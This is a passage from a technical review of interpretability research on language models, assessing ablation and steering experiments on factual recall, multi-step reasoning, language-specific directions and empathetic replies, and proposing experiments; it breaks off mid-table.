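Recall fell in all three models, and the ten-vector ablation almost eliminated it in the two small ones. This counts against any general claim that one-step recall does not need the J-space. Recall fell less in Qwen, the model most like Claude in architecture, but that result is less certain. With only 36 questions, the true survival rate under the ten-vector ablation could plausibly be from 48% to 78%.

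Removing the answer's vector did more harm than removing the vector for the concept in the question. This is hard to interpret because a model without its "Paris" vector may still recall the answer but be unable to output it, which is the problem the exemption is meant to avoid. In Qwen, however, removing the answer's vector alone broke 17 answers, while the ten-vector ablation broke 13. The ten vectors therefore probably did not include the answer's vector on many of the questions, so a blocked output is unlikely to explain all of the damage from the ten-vector ablation.

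### How recall can follow an exchange and survive an ablation

The France-to-China test by Gurnee and colleagues seems to conflict with the claim that recall bypasses the J-space. Swapping the concept in a one-step question, such as one about the capital of France, redirected the answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength.

A model that draws on two sources of information could show both results. Suppose later layers add up the evidence for each answer from the J-space and from elsewhere in the residual stream. For the capital of France, the J-space contributes 2 to "Paris" and the other source contributes 1.

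| Intervention | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Beijing" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | Paris |
| Exchange "France" for "China" in the J-space | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 | Beijing |
| Remove "France" from the J-space | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | Paris |

The ablated model still answers correctly because nothing competes with the remaining evidence, even though the intact model got two thirds of its evidence from the J-space. Correct answers after an ablation therefore don't show whether the model normally uses the J-space. Researchers who also measured the lead of "Paris" over "Beijing" would see that it fell from 3 to 1.

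The same arithmetic can explain the failed exchanges. If the other source contributes 3 instead of 1, an exchange gives "Paris" 3 and "Beijing" 2, so the answer does not change. A double-strength exchange changes the J-space contribution from 2 to −2 for "Paris" and from 0 to 4 for "Beijing". The totals are then 1 for "Paris" and 4 for "Beijing", so the answer becomes "Beijing". In Sonnet 4.5, most failed exchanges did leave the original answer ranked first, often with the intended answer ranked lower.

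Doubling the strength does not help every model. Wang and Reid found that it cut successes from 73 to 14 in Ouro and from 25 to 2 in Huginn. A change that large may push a small model's activations into a state that its later layers cannot use.

Some exchanges may also fail because the two vectors are too similar. The size of the change is proportional to the distance between the two unit vectors, which is √(2 − 2c) if their cosine similarity is c. In Ouro, c averaged 0.36 for pairs of countries and 0.67 for pairs of months, so exchanging months changes the activation about 28% less than exchanging countries, if the amounts exchanged are equal. The exchange worked in 33 of 48 trials with countries and 16 of 48 with months. But it failed in all 48 trials with numbers, whose vectors were slightly less similar than those for months, so similarity is at most part of the explanation.

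The results for Qwen fit the two-source account. Exchanging the concept in the question redirected the answer in 42% of trials, while removing its vector made only 28% of correct answers incorrect. The exchange trials seem to include questions that Qwen got wrong without intervention, so the gap may be wider for questions it normally answers correctly.

### Disabling components that specialise in recall

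Two other research groups damaged recall while leaving some forms of reasoning largely intact. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on recall and reasoning tasks, then switched these components off or replaced their activations.

| Components disabled | Change in recall score | Change in reasoning score |
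|---|---|---|
| Those associated with recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those associated with reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| A random set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is a small double dissociation. The researchers used 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, so a 15-point fall amounts to four or five questions. With so few questions, they probably chose the components using the same ones they tested them on, which would exaggerate the effect. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the abstract mentions the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and the conclusion lists other models as future work.

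The paper is also inconsistent about where the two abilities are located. It places recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, from layer 17 of 28 onwards. But in the cross-validation results, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those favouring recall extended as far as layer 25.

The reasoning tasks also differ from two-hop questions. Some are linguistics puzzles that require the model to infer the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Others state which country a capital belongs to and which continent that country is on, then ask for the capital's continent, so the prompt contains the answer. The comparison is therefore between questions that require stored facts and questions that supply the facts, as with TriviaQA and SQuAD. The results are evidence that a model uses partly different components to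 retrieve a fact, but they do not show that retrieval and multi-hop reasoning are separate.

### Removing rarely used parts of the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the stronger evidence. The researchers edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, to remove the parts of its MLPs that matter for only a few texts. They identified these parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions the model uses often and low for those it uses only occasionally.

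The method breaks each weight matrix W into simple components, each of which reads from one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. It estimates the curvature of a component by multiplying two numbers, μ for the input direction and λ for the output direction. The edited matrix keeps the components with the highest curvature:

W′ = sum of (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ, over the pairs (i, j) that it keeps

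For example, two output directions with λ of 4 and 1 and two input directions with μ of 3 and 1 make four components, with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the total curvature in three layers. In this example, that would mean keeping the component with curvature 12 and deleting the other three.

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
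| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Comparing factual questions with and without a source is especially useful because TriviaQA appears in both forms. The edited model could still understand the questions and produce answers when it had the relevant Wikipedia page, but it had partly lost access to the facts. The J-space experiments lack this comparison, so they do not show whether the ablated Sonnet failed at trivia because it could not retrieve the facts or because it could not compose an answer.

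The damage to arithmetic was similarly narrow. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. The edit also did some general harm, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. But general harm should also lower scores on difficult logic problems, and those scores held up.

These results are nearly the reverse of those from J-space ablation, which harmed two-hop reasoning and spared MMLU. The two sets of results do not establish a double dissociation, because the models and tasks were different. The logic tasks supply the rules the model needs, but a two-hop question requires two stored facts, so damage to recall can look like damage to reasoning. If an edit leaves each fact available 80% of the time and the losses are independent, the model will have both facts for only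 64% of two-hop questions.

How well the model recalls a fact after the edit also depends on how common the fact is. Accuracy changed by only a few points on frequently mentioned relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive. Tests that use only capitals and other famous facts could therefore miss most of the damage.

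### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would take one set of facts, both common and rare, and test each in four ways: as an open-ended question, as a multiple-choice question, with a source passage provided, and as the second step of a two-hop question. It would include only facts that the intact model gets right in all four forms, so that differences between the forms after ablation could not be due to facts the model never knew.

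The researchers would run the free-answer questions with and without protecting the answer's J-lens vector from ablation. They could restrict both versions to the early workspace layers to avoid just preventing the model from saying the word. In the naming experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 could still name an implied country after that country's vector was ablated in layers 38 to 54, so an ablation there does not necessarily block the output.

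If free-answer recall survives both with and without the exemption for the answer's vector, the exemption does not explain its survival. If recall survives only with the exemption, the exemption has made it look less dependent on the J-space than it is. If recall fails in both versions but the model can still answer multiple-choice and source-passage questions, then producing a fact from memory needs the J-space, while recognising or copying it does not. The existing TriviaQA result makes this third outcome a serious possibility.

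For the two-hop questions, the researchers would also protect the vector for the unstated intermediate concept. If accuracy then recovers, losing that concept caused the failure. If it does not, the ablation must have disrupted something else, perhaps recall of the second fact.

Each version would need a matched-norm control in directions the model uses. The researchers should record both accuracy and the correct answer's margin over the next-best answer. Qwen3.6-27B would be a practical model to use, since its weights are public and Wang and Reid have already computed its J-lens.

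## Does multi-step reasoning depend on particular directions?

J-space ablation reduces performance on two-hop questions more than on any other task with a reported result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that ablation significantly reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on 50 two-hop questions, including one about the animal that spins webs. The heavy setting lowered accuracy from almost perfect to near zero.

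The random-direction control covered only the medium band of layers, so the near-zero score at the heavy setting has no matching control. Part of the further loss at that setting may come from disturbing more layers, regardless of which directions the ablation removed.

The wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations. A model that has lost "spider" but otherwise works normally should answer with a plausible number of legs, such as 4, while a badly disrupted model might not give a number at all. The ablated model produced plausible generic text on ordinary documents, and a breakdown of the two-hop errors would show whether its wrong answers were also plausible.

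### Writing, translating and decoding

Heavy ablation also made Sonnet 4.5 much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, decoding Caesar ciphers, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Each of these tasks plausibly requires the model to work out something it doesn't write. Decoding "Khoor" as "Hello" requires keeping track of a three-letter shift. Completing "puppy is to dog as kitten is to" requires identifying the relation between a young animal and an adult. Writing a sonnet requires planning rhymes before the end of the line.

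How much thought a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict whether ablation will harm a model's performance on it. Ablation harmed performance on Caesar ciphers, which are mechanical, and on translation, which a fluent bilingual may do with little effort. Yet the ablated model could still find the odd one out, a common task on intelligence tests. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the task requires. By that criterion, finding the odd one out should arguably need the J-space too, since the model has to infer what the other items have in common.

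Sonnets also did much worse than short stories, which the ablated model wrote almost as well as before. But the two tests used different ablations, with the story test covering only layers 38 to 54 on the 100-point scale, so the difference may not come from planning rhymes.

### Solving the same problems with and without working

The battery also includes two versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working before answering in one version and answered directly in the other. Ablation reduced its accuracy substantially less when it wrote out its working.

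This comparison is more informative than one between different tasks, because the problems and correct answers are the same. It also helps us estimate the most general damage the ablation could have done. Suppose a solution takes five written steps and the ablated model still solves 90% of the problems it could solve before. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it must get each step right about 98% of the time, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. A model that can still read a problem, choose an operation and carry it out that reliably has not suffered severe general damage. Its main loss would be the ability to complete several steps before writing anything.

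Gurnee and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that a model no longer has to hold an intermediate result in the J-space once it has written it down. When Opus 4.5 answers the earlier sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, without writing out the steps, the three values it has to compute rise together in the J-lens readout, then separate at around layer 71.

| Value | Calculation | When it tops the J-lens readout | Where changing it changes the answer |
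|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | First, at around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | In the final layers | In the last few layers |

The last column comes from a separate test that doesn't use the J-lens. To change 21 to 30, for example, the researchers would average the model's activations over many prompts in which the first sum is 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it is 21, and add the difference at a single layer. The model should then answer 67 (30 × 2 + 7). Changing the first sum at layers well before or after layer 71 had no effect. Presumably the model overwrites an early change when it computes the sum, and has already used the result by the later layers.

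If the model writes "4 + 17 = 21" first, it can read 21 from the text at the first layer and use the whole network for the next step. Without written working, it has to compute all three results in a single pass through the layers. At about eight layers a step, starting from layer 71, only two more steps would fit before the workspace ends at around layer 92. This is a rough extrapolation from one sum, but it suggests why long calculations are difficult to do without writing out the steps.

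Silent arithmetic also seems to compete with other uses of the J-space. In another experiment, the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The answer appeared among the top five tokens of the J-lens readout in 95% of trials. When the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits, this fell to 72%.

The first addition and parts of the later steps seem to happen outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers traced how J-lens vectors influenced one another during the same sum. They found one for "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into a single operation. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But the 2 never appeared as a J-lens vector. Replacing the 7 with another number made the corresponding answer more likely, but not the most likely. Most of the influence on the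 output came from the part of the activations outside the J-space.

Exempting likely outputs from ablation also gives the model an advantage when it writes out its steps. The J-lens vector for "21" is exempt when the model is about to write that number, but not when the model has to answer at once. The GSM8K result therefore doesn't show that the model can work out 21 without that vector.

### Could difficulty explain the pattern?

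Problems are harder to solve without writing out the steps, and any damage to a model tends to affect hard tasks first, so difficulty could partly explain the GSM8K gap. It explains the other results less well. The intact Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly, and large language models are good at translation, yet performance on both fell sharply. The MMLU score barely changed, even though MMLU includes questions that strong models get wrong.

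However, accuracy doesn't fully measure difficulty, because a model can get a question right by a narrow margin. Two-hop questions seem to be near the limit of what models of this generation can answer without writing out their reasoning. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a harder set of questions built from facts that models already know.

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
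|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, though newer models may well do better. So the 50 questions that Sonnet answered almost perfectly appear to be easy examples of a hard kind of task, and moderate general damage to the model might be enough to make it fail them.

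A fair test would pair each two-hop question with a one-step question about a more obscure fact, chosen so that the margin between the correct answer and the next most likely one is the same in the intact model. If ablation still reduced accuracy more on the two-hop questions, their difficulty would not explain the difference. Until someone runs such a test, the GSM8K comparison is the better evidence against general damage, because the ablated model can still carry out most of the individual steps.

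### A single direction for reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's activation has a high component along one direction when the model reasons and a low one when it relies on memory.

To find the direction, the researchers took activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions. GPT-4o rated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, and the researchers counted those above 0.5 as reasoning. They also counted GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM, as reasoning. For memory, they added PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

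The same direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. The component along this direction rose with GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary.

The paper gives the formula for directional ablation, but its main experiments use steering. Hong and colleagues added a multiple of the direction on reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple of it on memory questions, at one layer and for every token of the question. They tuned the strength on separate validation questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four base models (models without instruction training).

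| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +9.3 | +4.1 | +6.1 | +7.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +15.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +12.6 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.9 | +1.1 | 0 | +5.8 | +0.8 | +5.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +5.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +5.6 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The largest gains are all on MMLU-Pro. On the other four benchmarks, 13 of the 16 changes are smaller than three points. The main results include no comparison with a random vector whose strength was tuned the same way, so they don't show how much of the gain is specific to this direction.

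A smaller experiment has a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the wrong side of the boundary for their question type. Steering the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy started at 0 because they had selected only questions the model got wrong, so any intervention that changed some of the answers might have raised it.

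In the test closest to removal, Hong and colleagues subtracted the direction while models answered reasoning questions. They used GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, made by changing details such as the numbers. Accuracy fell more on the variants than on the original problems, where mild suppression helped slightly. They suggest that the models had seen some of the originals in training and could partly rely on memory. This is their most interesting result, because general damage would not obviously affect new versions of a problem more than the original. However, subtracting a fixed amount can push the component along the direction far below zero, so the result does not show what would happen if the direction were only removed.

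Even if this account is right, the J-space account could be right too. The direction would represent the type of question, which is the same for questions about spiders and about France. A model could use one direction to select an approach to a problem and many others to represent the intermediate results.

Another steering experiment points to a switch of this kind. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a single feature in Llama-3.3-70B at only the first generated token made the model reason step by step. The model was at least as accurate as when a prompt asked it to write out its reasoning, and its replies were shorter. But this kind of steering helped little once a model was already reasoning, so it seems to start the reasoning without supplying its content.

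### Models trained to reason at length

Many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In these models, too, a single direction can control how the reasoning proceeds. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 32 billion parameters each. In 84–89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer but typically restated it several times before stopping.

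To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposed answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activation at low ratings from the average at high ones. When they added this direction partway through a response, the model proposed about 4 fewer further answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to nearly 5 more answers and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. The direction therefore affects when the model stops checking its answer, but the model's ability to find the answer does not seem to depend on it.

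Attempts to steer towards correct reasoning have been less successful. *ChainSearch* (2026) tests several ways of finding a direction for correct reasoning, using a synthetic search task. Across 256 test problems, steering changed the length and form of the reasoning but did not consistently improve results. Stronger steering often changed more outcomes, some for the better and others for the worse. If one direction carried reasoning ability, strengthening it should have helped more consistently.

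*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) comes closer to an ablation test. It compares ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. For each question, the intervention targeted the answer token's direction from the unembedding matrix, at the last token position and one of four depths. On ProsQA, a test of reasoning over graphs, the 7-billion-parameter R1 version switched between right and wrong answers on 25–38% of the 60 questions (about 15 to 23), depending on the layer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the effects were minimal.

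These figures overstate the effect of removal. The intervention multiplied the amount it subtracted by a strength α of 1, 3, 5 or 10:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Only α = 1 removes the component. If the component starts at 2, α = 3 leaves −4 and α = 10 leaves −18, so the higher strengths push the model away from the answer. The reported result for each case uses the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The experiment also targets the answer rather than an intermediate step, so an effect could mean only that the model is less able to output the answer.

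Long written reasoning also complicates such tests because a model may write steps that it doesn't need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of written steps to task difficulty. On an easy problem, a model might compute the answer internally and write the steps anyway. Ablation could then disable that internal computation without changing the final score, because the model could use the written steps to reach the answer instead.

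### Removing language-specific directions

Sometimes removing directions makes a model reason better. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removed the directions that distinguish one language from another in ten open models, including several trained to reason at length. The researchers averaged each layer's activations at the final input token for each of 11 languages, then split these averages into a part common to all languages and a part that varied between them. They used subspace ablation, with adjustable strength, to remove the activations' component along the directions of variation. In the main experiments, they removed this component in the middle layers and restored it in later ones so that the model would still reply in the right language.

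Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models.

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7% | 48.2% |

These gains are small. They range from about 13 more correct answers in Qwen3-4B to about 96 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, out of 2,750 MGSM problems (250 in each of 11 languages). Their consistency across models is more persuasive than the size of any one gain, provided the researchers didn't use the test problems to choose the strength or the layers.

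Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and reasoning are separable inside the models. Another possibility is that the ablation just moves the model's processing towards English, the language it reasons best in. When they removed the language component from Qwen2.5-7B, its activations for other languages moved towards those for English, and it increasingly replied in English. But a shift towards English can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved on the English problems, from 79.2% to 84.8%.

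Removing the language component improved reasoning at almost every layer, but in the upper layers it made models much worse at replying in the language of the question. This partly supplies the converse result missing from the J-space experiments, where exchanging languages in Sonnet's J-space changed what the model inferred but not the language in which it continued a passage. These results suggest that inference and the choice of output language depend on partly different directions. They are not a true double dissociation, because the models and interventions differed and Zhao and colleagues' problems don't require the model to reason silently.

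### Switching off attention heads

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that carry out reasoning by scoring attention heads on how their activity varied together as a model solved problems. Some heads seemed mainly to combine information and others mainly to preserve it. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, reasoning accuracy fell most when combining heads were switched off, moderately when random heads were, and least when preserving heads were.

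*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) also reports that switching off selected heads generally did more harm than switching off an equal number of random ones. After heads were switched off, some models kept producing text that resembled reasoning but never reached "The answer is". Others mixed people and quantities from the worked examples in the prompt into the problem they had to solve.

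These results show that some heads matter more than others for reasoning, but not what information they carry. A head can move "spider", "France" and 21 at different times, so switching it off may cause errors on many different questions. Removing the vector for "spider" should mainly affect questions about spiders. The location of the heads may also matter. If the middle layers are generally more important, the fairest control for combining heads would be other heads from the same layers.

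### One direction or many

When a model answers without written working, the evidence best suggests that multi-step reasoning depends on a changing set of concept directions. Removing the active J-lens vectors prevents Sonnet 4.5 from answering two-hop questions, and swapping one intermediate concept for another often changes the answer to match. The evidence for a single direction comes mostly from steering and concerns how a model approaches a problem or when it stops. Neither account is complete, since Sonnet does some of its arithmetic outside the J-space. The evidence for concept directions comes mainly from Claude, and in Qwen3.6-27B swapping the intermediate concept worked less well than swapping the answer.

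Researchers could compare the accounts by removing one direction at a time from a single model, across a band of layers so that later layers cannot easily restore it. The table shows what each account predicts for two-hop questions that the intact model answers correctly.

| Direction removed | One reasoning direction | Changing concept directions | Reasoning spread over many directions |
|---|---|---|---|
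| Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction | Most questions fail | Little change | Little change |
| Vector for the question's own intermediate | Little change | That question fails | Small loss |
| Vector for another question's intermediate | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Each ablation would need a matched-norm control and a set of one-step questions of equal difficulty. The most important ablation would remove only the "spider" vector, because the J-space ablation removes ten vectors at once and cannot show whether losing "spider" in particular caused the failure. If removing that vector alone made the model fail the question about legs, the researchers could let it write "spider" before answering. If it then answered correctly, that would show that the model could still retrieve the number of legs a spider has and that the ablation had removed only the intermediate concept.

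## Do empathetic responses depend on a direction?

Removing directions linked to empathy has barely changed the replies of most of the models discussed here. However, the tests could have missed small or moderate effects, and empathy is harder to score than factual accuracy or arithmetic. J-space ablation affects emotional language much more clearly, but researchers measured this in descriptions of feelings, not in replies to someone in distress.

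A model may do three things with the earlier message from someone whose father has died and who cannot face clearing out his flat. It may detect that the writer is distressed, which only requires classifying the text. It may reply with empathy, for instance by acknowledging the loss before it mentions the flat. It may also describe what the writer feels, as a novelist would. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a small classifier can detect distress without being able to reply, and a model can write "I'm sorry for your loss" without working out anything about this particular loss.

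### Removing empathy directions from three models

In *Detection != Reliable Control*, Haoran Jisun tested empathetic replies directly, using two qualities from EPITOME, a scheme for rating supportive messages. A reply shows recognition, the cognitive side of empathy, when it conveys an understanding of what the person is going through, and resonance, the affective side, when it expresses warmth or shared feeling.

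1. For each quality, take 100 counselling exchanges that rate high on it and 100 that rate low.
2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each exchange, and subtract the low group's average from the high group's.
3. Choose the layer where the two groups differ most after allowing for differences in surface wording.
4. Remove that layer's direction from every layer and token position while the model replies to new prompts.
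5. Compare the replies with those the model gives after the removal of each of five random directions.

GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 7 for cognitive and affective empathy, with no information about which intervention had produced it. The table shows the change in the cognitive rating on 15 prompts, relative to removing random directions. The last row uses a direction from the models' own replies, in case reading empathy and writing it involve different directions.

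| Direction removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9b | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.03 |
| Resonance | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| From the model's own replies | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

With so few prompts, the experiment could detect only changes of about one point or more. A fall from 5 to 4.5 in Llama or Qwen could have gone unnoticed, so the results rule out only a strong dependence on these directions.

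Jisun repeated the test of Gemma's Recognition direction with 50 prompts. Removing the direction lowered the cognitive rating by 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.51), a smaller fall than in the earlier test, and the affective rating by 0.24. Much of this seems to come from shorter replies. Removing the direction shortened the average reply from 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so the loss of 34 words alone would lower the rating by about 0.23 points. After adjustment for length and prompt, the fall in the cognitive rating was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

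A second scorer, a classifier that Jisun trained on EPITOME's labelled examples to rate each quality from 0 to 2, gave a clearer result. Gemma's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and the difference was still 0.19 after adjusting for length and prompt. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, so long replies gain little from their length. The affective score stayed near the maximum, which suggests that Gemma's replies remained warm but conveyed less understanding.

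Adjusting for length can also remove part of a real effect. If Gemma stops after a short acknowledgement because it can't add anything more about the person's situation, the shorter response is part of the loss of empathy. The adjusted figure from GPT-4o may therefore be too low, while the unadjusted one is probably too high.

There are other reasons to doubt that Gemma has a dedicated direction for understanding people. Removing a random direction changes an activation very little, so the comparison with random directions doesn't show what an equally large change in some other direction would do. The Recognition direction also comes from layer 40 of 42, close to the output, and adding it there at full strength made the text degenerate into repetition, so removing it may disturb how Gemma writes in general.

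Gemma's two empathy directions also point in substantially opposite ways. Ablation removes a direction's component whether it is positive or negative, so removing one direction also removes part of the other. Removing Resonance also significantly changed the classifier results, but not the judge results. This makes it harder to attribute the Recognition result to one specific quality.

### How reliable are the scores?

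Jisun first checked whether each scorer could distinguish replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. GPT-4o, a second AI judge and the classifier all did so easily for affective empathy. For cognitive empathy, GPT-4o again distinguished the two groups in every model, but the second judge did so only for Gemma, and the classifier failed for Qwen. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two judges' agreement was 0.70 to 0.84 on affective ratings and −0.02 to 0.44 on cognitive ratings.

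A finer test used 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and closing. In each pair, one reply showed understanding by naming the person's particular experience, and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier rated the first reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. Its cognitive part had never predicted the middle level on 617 test examples, so it effectively distinguishes only between understanding being present and absent, and could miss a partial loss of understanding. The drop in Gemma is easier to interpret because it is about as large as the gap between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts.

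Human raters did no better. Given hand-written pairs of replies, six volunteers picked the warmer one in 23 of 42 choices and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, which is close to guessing. Either the volunteers were poor at the task or the pairs differed less than Jisun intended. Jisun therefore draws no conclusion from the volunteers' failure to distinguish steered replies from ordinary ones.

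The same problem appears in work that steers towards empathy. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built vectors in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* for the three qualities in EPITOME: emotional reaction, interpretation (which corresponds to Recognition) and exploration (such as asking a follow-up question). They scored the same replies with a classifier and with GPT-5-mini, both on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when they added twice the vector for each quality.

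| Quality | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | GPT-5-mini, before | GPT-5-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| Interpretation | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| Exploration | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.48 |

According to the classifier, the unsteered model rarely interpreted the person's situation, and steering more than tripled its score. GPT-5-mini rated the unsteered model as close to perfect, which left steering almost no room to improve it. Ha and colleagues note that their classifiers for interpretation and exploration mostly give 0 or 2, which may exaggerate the gains. An ablation study that used only one of these scorers could reach quite different conclusions depending on which it used.

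### Steering towards and away from empathy

Despite these disagreements, steering seems to change how warm a reply is. Ha and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 200 posts from people seeking support. At layer 15, adding the vector for emotional reaction raised the classifier's score by 0.08 to 0.12 in all three models, and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.22 to 0.29. GPT-5-mini's ratings moved in the same directions. Each vector is the full difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring examples, so these are large interventions.

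Jisun also found an effect on warmth. Adding the Resonance direction raised the affective score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Qwen's gain was about a quarter of the difference in score between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Twelve random directions of the same size raised Qwen's score by only 0.016 on average, so the size of the added direction does not explain the result. The classifier may still give higher scores to emotional vocabulary that a human reader would not find more empathetic.

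Large changes in wording are weaker evidence that empathetic responses depend on a direction. Ablating the Recognition direction changed much of the wording in a typical reply, but ablating random directions changed about as much when Jisun matched their size. For example, two replies to a person whose sibling had stopped speaking to them shared few words, but both acknowledged the pain and offered reassurance, and GPT-4o rated them almost the same.

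Steering one quality also affects the others. When Ha and colleagues added the exploration vector to Llama, the exploration score rose by 0.57 and the score for emotional reaction fell by 0.225. They suggest that questions may have replaced sympathetic remarks. The exploration and interpretation vectors also overlap, with cosine similarities of −0.45 to −0.53, so ablating either would change the component along the other. After the researchers subtracted from each vector the part it shared with the other two, steering Llama with the interpretation vector had only half its original effect.

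Prompts can make a model's responses less empathetic without moving its activations far along these directions. Telling a model to be a cynical person lowered the score for emotional reaction by up to 0.74, much more than subtracting the vector did. Averaged over all the personas that Ha and colleagues tried, only about 3% of the squared length of the change in activations lay in the space spanned by the three vectors, though this is well above the roughly 0.07% expected for a random three-dimensional subspace. The other 97% need not all concern empathy, since a persona also changes vocabulary and style. But the small movement along the emotional-reaction vector suggests that other changes in activations can also make responses less empathetic.

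### Pushing one model until it broke

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied a more practical kind of empathy, the willingness to set aside a task to help someone. In one scenario, the model plays a game where it must collect coins and sees someone being harassed. Adding the empathy direction to Qwen2.5-7B led the model to intervene. When the direction was subtracted, the model noted the harassment but kept collecting coins.

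The study's third model, after Qwen and Phi-3, was Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 without safety guardrails. Steering Dolphin towards empathy worked in 94.4% of tests. Steering it away from empathy produced empty replies, fragments of code, or the word "move" over and over. Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but acknowledges that one uncensored model isn't enough to establish this.

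The relative strength of the steering may be part of the explanation. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a unit vector, but the distance between empathetic and task-focused text along that vector differs greatly between models. The table divides the highest steering strength by that distance.

| Model and layer | Distance between the two kinds of text | Strongest push | Ratio | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
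| Qwen, layer 16 | 12.34 | 20 | 1.6 | 100% |
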